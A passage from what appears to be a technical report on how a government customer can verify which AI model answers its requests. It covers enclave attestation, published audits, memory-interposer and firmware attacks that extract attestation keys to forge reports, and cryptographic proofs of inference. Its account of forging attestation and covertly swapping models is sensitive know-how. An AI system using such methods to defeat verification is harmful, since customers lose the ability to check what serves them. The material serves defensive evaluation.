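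Google's system is the most relevant to a government that wants a leading closed model, because it runs Gemini. The phone checks the attestation of only the first server it connects to, so it verifies the model servers only indirectly. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### What a public log reveals

Transparency logs usually use a tree of hashes like Modelwrap's, which produces one short value that would change if any entry did. The operator signs that value. Anyone who kept an earlier signed value can check that the operator has only added entries since then.

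A provider that wants to give the ministry a special version of its software has to log that version, because the ministry's program refuses to connect to any server whose measurement is missing from the log. Other people can then see an unexplained entry. This works only if somebody watches the log and everyone sees the same one. A log operator could hide the entry from everyone else by showing the ministry a different list, which is a good reason to prefer a log run by an independent body.

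Apple publishes its software images within 90 days of logging them, so an iPhone can send a request to a program that no outsider has yet been able to inspect. Inspection can also miss flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported a flaw in the code that sets up Apple's servers. An attacker who could supply a server's configuration could write files with full privileges during startup and redirect the server's telemetry to their own machine. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. One of the checks that might have prevented the problem was an empty function in source code that Apple had already published.

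The case is also an argument for publishing, because the researcher found the flaw in the test environment that Apple provides to outsiders. A similar flaw in a closed system could have remained much longer.

### What outside reviewers found

Meta's system has had the most thorough published scrutiny. The security firm Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks on it and listed 28 issues, eight of high severity, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Attackers could have used these eight to get around the system's privacy guarantees, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

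Two of the high-severity findings bear directly on verification. First, Meta's attestation reports originally contained no nonce from the client, so an old report stayed valid forever. Someone who had once physically extracted a key from a server could have used it with that old report to impersonate an attested machine. Meta fixed this problem. Second, nobody outside Meta could rebuild the software and compare hashes. Trail of Bits noted that changing a single instruction in one program might be enough to add a backdoor, and that independent reviewers had no feasible way to detect it.

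It is less clear whether Meta has resolved the second problem. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reported that Meta addressed all the issues before release, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reported only partial progress on rebuilding by the end of 2025. Both could be right if "addressed" includes partial fixes. Meta has since revised its security guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in March and October 2026, so its progress may have changed.

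NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing WhatsApp's AI system and judged its privacy protections strong, with warnings about critical dependencies, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. It also listed 21 weaknesses, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. In a separate review for Google, NCC Group (2025) spent at least 85 person-days on the architecture, on attestation and encryption between servers, and on components such as the relay and the log. Google describes the result as validation of its design.

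The companies under review commissioned this work, and the reviewers looked mainly for ways that users' text could leak. They could also read source code that ordinary customers cannot. A ministry that relied on such a review would have a competent opinion about one version of a system, and would have to check the log to learn when that version was no longer in use.

### Whom the guarantee protects

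An enclave can protect the customer's text, the model's weights, or both, but neither of these secrets is the model's identity. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a set of design principles for running models in enclaves that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025, sets out the distinction between the two secrets and describes three parties. The model owner has the weights, the data owner sends the text, and the service provider supplies the machines. For the ministry, these would be the AI company, the ministry itself and perhaps a cloud company.

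Under the principles, the model owner must be able to confirm which program is handling its weights, because a false program could steal them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a similar check for the customer, who owns the data, beneficial but optional. If a system leaves it out, they write, the customer has to trust the model owner as well as the service provider.

Their reference design protects the weights in the following way:

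1. The model owner encrypts the weights and stores them outside the enclave.
2. The enclave starts a loading program that contains no weights, and produces an attestation report that includes a newly generated public key.
3. A key server checks the report. If the measurement is on its approved list, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can read it.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights, loads the model and begins answering requests.

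In this exchange, the key server verifies the machine on behalf of the model owner. The ministry could verify the same report but would learn little about the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models and seldom needs changing. With such a loader, the measurement would be the same whether the enclave had loaded the model the ministry tested, an older one or an altered copy. A developer could add a hash of the weights to the measurement, as Tinfoil does, but the design does not need one to keep the weights and the customer's data secret.

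The ministry also needs to settle who can read the loader's source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable either for the model owner and the service provider to share the code between themselves or for the code to be open source. Only open source lets the data owner read it too. Both organisations also recommend reproducible builds, since a party that controls the build could add something before compiling.

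Fear of theft explains much of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to RAND's five security levels for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers from state-sponsored groups up to the most capable nation-states, and RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models at those levels. To the provider, a foreign government that wants to host such a model is therefore both a customer and a possible thief.

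The conflict is clearest in the sealed-weights arrangement. NVIDIA has published a reference design for companies that want to run a closed model on their own machines. The provider keeps "exclusive control" of the weights and source code, and both sides can verify that inference runs in an approved environment that nobody has tampered with. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer decides which data may enter and what the system may log, but cannot see unencrypted weights, keys or the model's internals. A state that adopted this design would gain considerable control over its citizens' letters, but to identify the model it would still need the provider to commit to a hash of the weights and include that hash in the attestation evidence.

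### Closed models in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no leading closed model appears to give customers evidence of its weights that they can check. Gemini in Private AI Compute comes closest, but Google's ledger lists programs, and the phone has to rely on Google's servers to verify each other. Apple's newest cloud models draw on Gemini technology, but Apple promises to publish only the software that runs them. Cohere offers customers better tools for checking, but only for smaller models, and it doesn't list the weights among the things it measures.

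Anthropic has published design principles, and OpenAI's long-term roadmap includes client-side encryption for ChatGPT that would keep conversations secret even from OpenAI. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave a probability of about 70% that both companies would launch enclave-based services by mid-2027. These services would not necessarily help the ministry identify the model, because a service can keep letters secret without showing the customer which weights process them.

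## What laboratory attacks have shown about secure enclaves

The certificates behind an attestation report show that the signing key came from a genuine chip, but they can't rule out that someone has copied the key since. Anyone with a copy can sign a report with any contents, and the ministry's verifier will accept it. Between September 2025 and May 2026, academic researchers published four attacks that could be used to obtain such keys, and none needed expensive equipment.

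Three of the attacks require someone to open the server and fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. The fourth uses only software. The table relies on SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* for the first attack and on a statement from the Belgian university KU Leuven for the second. For the other two, it relies on the researchers' own accounts, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module.

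| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | Result | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on DDR4 servers | Limited physical | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside AMD confidential virtual machines | Out of scope |
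| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | The secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys | First step fixed in 2021; no action on the second |

### Attacks through the memory modules

A processor with an enclave encrypts data before sending it to memory, so a person who taps the connection should see only unreadable data. On current server chips, however, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper without the key can tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret from the repetitions. Intel's earlier enclaves, for personal computers, did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that the move to servers raised the amount of memory an enclave could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, but sacrificed the stronger encryption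 and protection against tampering. A large AI model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so a ministry cannot solve the problem by returning to the old design.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. It obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The researchers used the key to forge reports and tried them on four blockchain networks. On the test version of one, Secret Network, a forged report was enough to join and receive the seed that the network's genuine machines share. Such networks resemble the ministry's situation more than ordinary cloud computing does, because they use enclaves to avoid having to trust the people who run the machines.

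Battering RAM interferes with memory traffic as well as reading it. It gets around the software fixes that Intel and AMD made in response to BadRAM, a related attack that KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published in 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can repair the underlying weakness. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace, and its examples of possible attackers include data-centre maintenance staff and governments conducting large-scale surveillance.

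WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by a group that included some of the WireTap researchers, extended the approach to DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected products as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, which include the chips that run Intel's confidential virtual machines. Earlier work estimated that this kind of equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and think a hobbyist could do the same.

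On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on a single small enclave. The researchers extracted its key from servers that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", the highest status, so current firmware did not prevent the attack. With the key, they could sign any report they liked. The forum article describes a forged TDX report that passed at the highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense.

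The result for AMD was narrower, because AMD's attestation key does not sit in main memory as Intel's does. The researchers instead took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. This recent AMD feature is meant to stop the hypervisor from observing encrypted memory. The attack still matters to the ministry, because its software relies on a private key in the virtual machine's memory to confirm that its connection ends inside the attested machine. A host that copied that key could pose as the machine while the attestation report remained genuine.

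### Passing NVIDIA's check without an enclave

Chuang and colleagues used dstack, software from the enclave host Phala for running containers in confidential virtual machines, to test how such attacks could affect AI services. They ran two applications on it, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran on hardware with no enclave protection.

The researchers passed off a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without stealing a key from NVIDIA. The processor's report would normally expose this, because it covers the program that collects the GPU's evidence. Once they could forge the processor's report, the GPU's report showed only that a real NVIDIA chip was running in confidential mode somewhere.

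If the provider runs its own servers and has copied one Intel key, it can forge the report that the ministry's software requests. The forged report contains the nonce the ministry sent, the public key for the connection, and the approved measurement, including the root hash of the approved weights. Every check succeeds, even though the letter about housing benefit goes to a smaller model with a different system prompt. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they could read a customer's data, and even return incorrect output, while attestation appeared to succeed.

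A copied key also works away from the server it came from. The provider would need to open only one machine, once, and could do this in a workshop far from its data centre, so an inspector who later searched the data centre for interposers would find none.

There was no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. Attestation also still makes cheating harder to do and to excuse. A provider that doesn't use it can switch models by editing a routing rule, and can call the switch a mistake if a customer notices. To cheat despite attestation, someone has to extract a key and write software that forges reports, and several employees would probably know. A company that only wanted to save computing costs would be taking a large risk for a small gain, but a provider under pressure from a state might decide the risk was worth taking.

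### A root secret taken by software alone

Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, targeted the attestation key in AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They assume an attacker who controls all the host's software and can replace the firmware. Server operators can replace firmware through remote management tools, without opening the case. In 2021, researchers extracted the same secret from chips up to this generation, but only by tampering with the hardware.

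AMD had designed the keys to remain secure even if someone found flaws in old firmware. Each chip repeatedly hashes a built-in root secret to produce the signing key for its current firmware version, with more rounds of hashing for older versions. Since nobody can reverse a hash, an attacker who takes over a chip with old firmware gets that version's key but cannot use it to derive the key for a newer version. A ministry that insists on recent firmware should therefore be safe even if the old firmware has flaws.

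Shen and Qin recovered the root secret, from which anyone can compute the key for every version. They first used MilanLaunchy to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then used BadFuse to exploit weak protection of the place where the chip stores the secret.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. According to Shen and Qin, AMD replied to their report on the second step that an internal expert saw no need for action, because an attacker would first have to succeed with MilanLaunchy.

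A firmware fix offers weak protection when the host is the suspect, because the host decides which firmware to install. The original flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and Shen and Qin point out that this code does not stop anyone from reinstalling older firmware. AMD protected customers by preventing a chip with old firmware from signing as one with new firmware, but someone with the root secret can produce that signature anyway.

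Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and AMD certifies each key for one identified chip, so a secret taken from a Milan processor can't be used to impersonate a newer one. A ministry can protect itself by refusing reports from Milan processors, and should probably put this in the contract, since a provider may have many such servers.

### Why the chip makers and the ministry see different risks

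Intel and AMD both say the protection they promise does not cover attacks that use interposers. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 document in which it described its memory encryption as giving limited confidentiality, and no integrity protection, against an attacker with physical access. Intel planned no CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation.

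In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is the very threat enclaves are supposed to stop. The disagreement is partly about who the customer is. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company mostly fears hackers, other tenants and a rogue administrator attacking through software. It trusts the cloud company to guard the building. The forum article lists armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security at Google's data centres, which would make it hard for an outsider to get in and attach an interposer.

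The ministry may suspect the provider itself. A provider that hosts its own model has daily physical access to the servers, controls the operating system and can practise attacks on identical machines. Its guards keep outsiders away from the hardware but do not protect it from the provider. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain systems, whose designers used enclaves to avoid trusting operators even though the chip makers expected operators to provide physical security.

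The risk is lower when an independent cloud company runs the servers, because the provider would need help from that company or from a corrupt employee there.

### Patches and revocation

Chip makers can repair many flaws, and attestation lets customers confirm the repair. AMD fixed a fault in how its processors check the signature on microcode, the low-level instructions that the company can update after sale, and a confidential virtual machine can verify the fix through its attestation report. Shen and Qin list several other attacks, in which a hostile hypervisor corrupted a confidential virtual machine. AMD responded to these with updates that carry a higher version number, and a ministry benefits from them if its verifier requires a recent version. In late 2025, AMD also released updates for an issue that it considers outside its threat model, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary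 Code Execution*.

Some attacks rely on what the report leaves out. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it a set of tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs. In work that Shen and Qin cite, Takekoshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that a malicious host could use the tables to put its own code into the kernel. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server, according to the forum article. The report is then genuine and the approved software did load, but the host has added its own code. Intel's firmware measures the tables if the operator has configured it correctly, so the ministry should ask whether its host's setup measures them.

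NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs has had less outside scrutiny. Gu and colleagues found that it encrypts the contents of messages between the processor and the GPU, but not the data that describes the message queues.

Updates cannot remove the weakness that interposers exploit, because it is in the processor's circuitry. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine. For fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, Intel recommends a mode that adds integrity protection, which it says can help against attacks like Battering RAM. It does not say the mode helps against passive listening attacks such as TEE.fail, which affected both generations. Programs can also disguise repeated values before storing them, but Chuang and colleagues expect this to be expensive. Hardening Intel's signing enclave alone would not be enough, since they also took a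 key directly from the enclave of Secret Network's own software.

Revoking the certificate is the usual remedy for a stolen key, but it works only when the victim discovers and reports the theft. A host that has copied a key from its own server has no reason to tell Intel. A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one, but a dishonest host could extract the new key too.

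### Proving where the machine is

If the hardware can't resist physical tampering, the ministry can try to establish that nobody had the chance to tamper with it. An ordinary attestation report doesn't help with this, because it identifies a genuine chip but contains no information about the building the chip is in.

The large cloud companies differ in whether they add their own signature to attestation reports. The forum article, from the first half of 2026, reports that Microsoft's attestation chain includes a Microsoft signature and that Amazon signs the reports of its Nitro enclaves. Nitro has no memory encryption, so its customers must trust Amazon completely. Google added no signature of its own to reports from ordinary confidential virtual machines, though its service for running containers had one. Anyone could therefore run Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get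 a report that looked as if it came from Google's cloud. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues propose combining the chip maker's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component whose certificate comes from the data centre's owner. Their protocol checks that both pieces of evidence describe the same physical machine. Otherwise, an operator could pair a report from a tampered machine with location evidence from an untouched one. They built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet have the runtime measurements the protocol needs.

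The design depends on the data centre being what Rezabek and colleagues call a disinterested third party. They assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future business from tampering with a customer's server than it could gain. That is reasonable if a ministry uses an American model on an unrelated company's cloud, where both companies would have to take part in the deception. It does not help if Google serves Gemini from its own data centres, because Google would be vouching for its own service.

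The Proof of Cloud Alliance has a registry that links chip identifiers to locations. Several independent organisations run it jointly, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. The charter plans for three levels of assurance, but only the first was operating when the forum article appeared. At that level, people check in person that a particular chip is under a particular operator's control. According to the article, this does not scale because someone has to verify every processor, and outsiders could not yet query the registry. A government that needs a few dozen servers would have far fewer processors to check than a global blockchain, and could send its own witness. The visit would still confirm only where the chip was that day, not whether someone had already copied its key.

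### Endorsement by an organisation

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses signed certificates instead of an extra security component. Every processor with enclaves has a unique identifier, which appears in the attestation report or in the chip maker's certificates. The organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for its processor's identifier. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the organisation has signed a certificate for that identifier.

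A forged report signed with a key stolen from an outside machine would fail, because the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to a chip's identifier and the organisation has never endorsed the outside chip. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate itself, without waiting for Intel or AMD. The additional check took about five milliseconds, compared with roughly 300 to 550 for obtaining evidence from a Trusted Platform Module. Sakurai's tool handles Intel, AMD and Arm chips, though the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware existed.

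Intel has a similar scheme for its own enclaves only, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner of a server signs its identifier. The forum article said the tools had not shipped, but according to Sakurai, Intel had added them to its attestation software by the end of August 2026. AMD gives registered cloud companies signing keys that tie a report to the company, but its documentation does not appear to offer them to other organisations. These keys may add little on Milan chips, since Shen and Qin explain that the keys reach the processor through a channel protected by the chip's own compromised key.

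All of these schemes depend on trusting whoever signs. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, whether through mismanagement or supply-chain tampering, and treats both as the organisation's responsibility. If the signing organisation is the provider, the ministry gains little more than a signed promise. The identifiers are still of some use, because the ministry could question a provider that claims to run 200 servers for it but always presents the same three chips.

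According to the forum article, every blockchain network that was affected by TEE.fail and published a response either already had some control over which operators could join or added one afterwards, rather than stay open to any machine with a valid attestation report. These networks had more reason than most to want attestation to suffice without trust in the operator, so their decision to restrict operators is good evidence that it currently does not.

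A second root of trust makes forgery harder, but it doesn't resolve who controls physical access to the servers. Apple's two-vendor rule for its servers in Google's data centres would stop an attacker who had only an Intel key. But one of the chips there is Google's Titan, and Google also runs the site.

### Hosting on the customer's own soil

A server's location matters less than who has physical access to it. If a foreign cloud company runs a data centre in the ministry's capital, its technicians have the same access as they would abroad. The government gains useful legal powers, such as inspection and prosecution, but an inspection would have to happen at the right moment to catch an attack, since the forum article puts TEE.fail's extraction time at about 15 minutes.

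If the state runs the building itself, as in the sealed-weights arrangement, the ministry could record the identifier of every processor at delivery, sign the identifiers as in TEE Anchor, and accept reports only from those chips. The provider might have copied a key before shipping the servers, so the ministry should buy the hardware separately or, as Sakurai suggests for Intel's enclaves, reset each machine's identity on arrival. A provider with no access to the network could do little even with a copied key, because it could not put a false server between the ministry and the real one.

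The same attacks now favour the state. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the provider's key server releases the weights' decryption key to any machine whose attestation report matches its list. A state that had extracted an attestation key could forge a matching report, receive the decryption key and copy the model. To prevent this, the provider could rely only on its trust in the state and whatever the contract says about inspection. A provider would therefore have good technical reasons to refuse sealed-weights deployments of its best models. It could ask for its own guards, cameras or locked cabinets, but each would give it back some of the physical access that the ministry wanted to remove.

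So the arrangement that gives the ministry the strongest evidence from an enclave also puts the provider at the greatest risk if someone breaks the enclave. This conflict doesn't arise with public weights, because the provider has no secret weights to protect.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Proof of location and endorsements both assume that an attacker has to steal a key to forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms, and both companies are withholding their methods. They say that they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which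 are meant to resist attack by quantum computers.

That reassurance does not cover attestation, because the Intel and AMD attestation keys in the attacks above use ECDSA, an older signature scheme based on elliptic curves that is not one of the post-quantum standards. It is not public whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms. Bloomingbit (December 2026), in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...*, relays a report that another common scheme is still intact, but this does not settle whether ECDSA is.

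If someone could compute an ECDSA signing key from the public key, they could forge reports from anywhere, without physical access to a server or help from its host. Endorsing chip identifiers would not stop this, because the forger could choose an endorsed chip to impersonate. Intel and AMD would have to switch attestation to a different signature scheme, and customers would have to find out which existing processors could support it. A weakness that made forgery easier but still impractical would matter much less.

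The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a briefing from the United States (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). Two of the companies whose models a ministry might want to verify currently know which algorithms are weak, but the ministry's own government may not, unless the United States has briefed it too.

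## How far cryptographic proofs can tie an answer to a model

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider can run the model on any hardware, and the ministry checks a file that the provider could not realistically have produced unless the reply follows from the weights it committed to. Unlike an attestation report, the proof does not depend on a secret that someone could copy from a chip. Proofs take a lot of computing time, which until recently made them impractical for large models.

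### Commitment, reply, proof

The usual arrangement works as Gong, Liu and Li describe in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026). The provider first publishes the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and order of its layers, and a commitment to the weights. The ministry sends its letter and receives a reply with a proof attached, or asks for the proof later. Its software then runs

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π)

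where A is the architecture, x the text that went into the model, y the reply, Com(W) the commitment to the weights W, and π the proof. The check succeeds only if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture turn x into y. The ministry needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

A proof system is sound if a provider with realistic computing power has only a tiny chance of getting the ministry to accept a false statement. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts that chance at one in 2^103, or about one in 10^31, for each attempt to cheat the proof system of the same name. If the system is also zero knowledge, its proofs reveal nothing except that the statement is true, which protects the provider's weights.

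Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and the ministry can't repeat all of that. Many recent systems rely on a protocol from 1992 called sumcheck. Suppose the provider claims that a sum of 2^n terms equals c:

Σ g(x) = c, over every x made of n zeros and ones

In each of n rounds, the provider sends a short polynomial. The verifier checks it against the previous claim and replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms left to check. After 24 rounds, a claim about 16.8 million terms has been reduced to a claim about the value of the polynomial g at one random point, which the verifier can check against what the provider committed to earlier. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most nd/|F|, where d is the degree of g in each variable and |F| is the size of the number system the random numbers come from. In Sable,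 |F| is about 2^124, so with 24 rounds and a degree of 3 the probability is below one in 2^117.

The ministry does not have to be online for this exchange. The provider's software derives each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the provider cannot simply pick convenient ones, and the whole exchange fits into a file that anyone can check later. For operations that are not sums or products, such as exponentials, the software reads results from a fixed table and proves that every result came from that table.

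### Why ordinary model arithmetic is hard to prove

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but GPUs usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which is one reason identical requests can get slightly different probabilities. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then based on different text. An exact proof needs one correct output for each input, which floating-point inference does not provide.

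Developers get around this by converting the model into an integer version in which a fixed rule governs every rounding step, but the conversion changes the model. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most probable token as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. The loss on practical tasks was smaller. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

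A ministry that wants proofs should therefore test and approve the integer version, and the provider should serve it. If the provider serves the ordinary model and uses the integer version only for proofs, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply.

A cheating provider could also exploit the way Sable does arithmetic. To run fast on GPUs, Sable keeps only the remainder after dividing each number by a prime of about 2.1 billion, so a provider could substitute a wrong number with the same remainder. One step in a model can add up 32,768 products of 8-bit integers, for a total of up to 537 million, which leaves little room to spare. Solberg therefore had to prove for every operation that the values stay small enough to prevent this.

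### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

Proof systems add computationally heavy cryptographic work to every elementary step of a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical slowdown at a factor of 1,000 or more.

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved inference for Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. According to Solberg, generating the proof took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one A100 GPU, after a one-time step of 986 seconds to commit to the weights. The proof was only about 200 kilobytes. *DeepProve*, an open-source system, has proven GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 from end to end, according to its developers.

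Proofs for larger models remained very slow to produce and check. VerInf, another open-source system, produced a proof for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, this took about 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on a single DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop computer. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours.

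In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100 GPU, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Such proofs would expose an attacker who tampers with the output as well as model substitution, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

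The jump from 13 to 400 billion parameters overstates the progress. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its many alternative parts for each token. It uses about 17 billion parameters per token, and FlashProve's proving time depends mostly on those. Solberg's figures imply a roughly 54-fold improvement on zkLLM per token and per parameter used, and some of that comes from a newer GPU.

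FlashProve also proves more tokens a second when it handles requests in batches after the model has answered them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for batches of 24, which take nearly four minutes each, and 17 tokens a second for a single request, which takes about a minute. Batches of 64 reached 123 tokens a second but were unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

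FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time per request as ordinary serving on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the baseline as the time the model needs to read text it already has. Writing new text is slower, so the multiple would probably be lower for a service that writes letters.

FlashProve relies on hash functions for its security, which Anthropic says makes it resistant to quantum computers. Breaking the elliptic-curve signatures behind Intel and AMD attestation would not in itself affect FlashProve. zkLLM is more exposed because its commitment relies on elliptic curves.

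The rest of the gap may also narrow. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report, summarizes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how several groups have sped up proofs over the past two years. The report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words. The ministry's system prompt, the citizen's letter and the reply would all have to fit within that limit, which rules out long letters and most attachments.

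By default, a proof checks only the token that follows the window and assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The proof takes the text in the window as given, including the earlier sentences of the reply, so a provider could alter those sentences and still get a valid proof for the last token. Solberg mentions an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice.

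FlashProve does not check random sampling either. It would suit a model like GPT-6 Astra poorly, since customers can't request greedy decoding by setting that model's temperature. A truncated reply also passes as a valid shorter one.

Anthropic's release includes two programs for checking proofs, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The developers proved in Lean that the slow program accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two programs agreed on every test proof. A ministry could keep the Lean program for disputes. However, FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team does not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

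### Proofs with other trade-offs

Sable covers more of each reply. One proof covers every token the model generated, the rule for when it stops, and any random sampling. The sampling seed depends on a number that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot choose the seed. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens at once. Solberg ran it on the open models Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the last of which is a mixture of experts. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. This was 50 times as long as the same work took in Sable's own integer engine, and about 90 times as long as in a faster standard engine.

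The proofs are large, at 106 to 477 MiB, and they are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a few of the committed values. Solberg calculates that a customer could reconstruct every weight after about 19,000 proofs. A ministry that received a proof with each of 100,000 letters a day would reach that number in under five hours. Sable is therefore suitable only for models with public weights until someone adds a zero-knowledge layer.

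Song, an independent researcher, objects to integer versions altogether, because they are not what providers really run. Song's FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project, leaves the ordinary floating-point service unchanged. The provider commits to the weights it has deployed and to a tolerance for rounding in each type of operation. After each reply, a background program draws random blocks of the computation and proves that each one is within tolerance. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples catch it with probability

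1 − (1 − σ)^k

The default setting is meant to catch replies in which at least half of the computation is wrong. A provider could skip just under half of it every time and still pass. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, make all of the computation wrong. Lowering the threshold from half to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

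FlashProve-Next has run on much smaller models than its title's reference to production services might suggest. Song produced a full proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in 450 seconds of GPU time. A development run used Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only one component, using public weights. Part of the zero-knowledge argument for the current version is still unresolved.

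Anchuri and colleagues give up more certainty for more speed. Their provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, and the customer checks each step along a random path from the output back to the input. They first tried checking isolated points, but many of those checks passed for a wrong model because it often differs visibly only in its late layers. In tests on Llama 2 7B and ResNet-18, an image classifier, proving took milliseconds instead of minutes, and several deliberate attempts to fake the values failed.

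The main guarantee of this scheme covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the promised model. A copy retrained to answer differently on a few topics might not differ enough for the guarantee to apply. The proofs also reveal information about the model.

| System | Largest run | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
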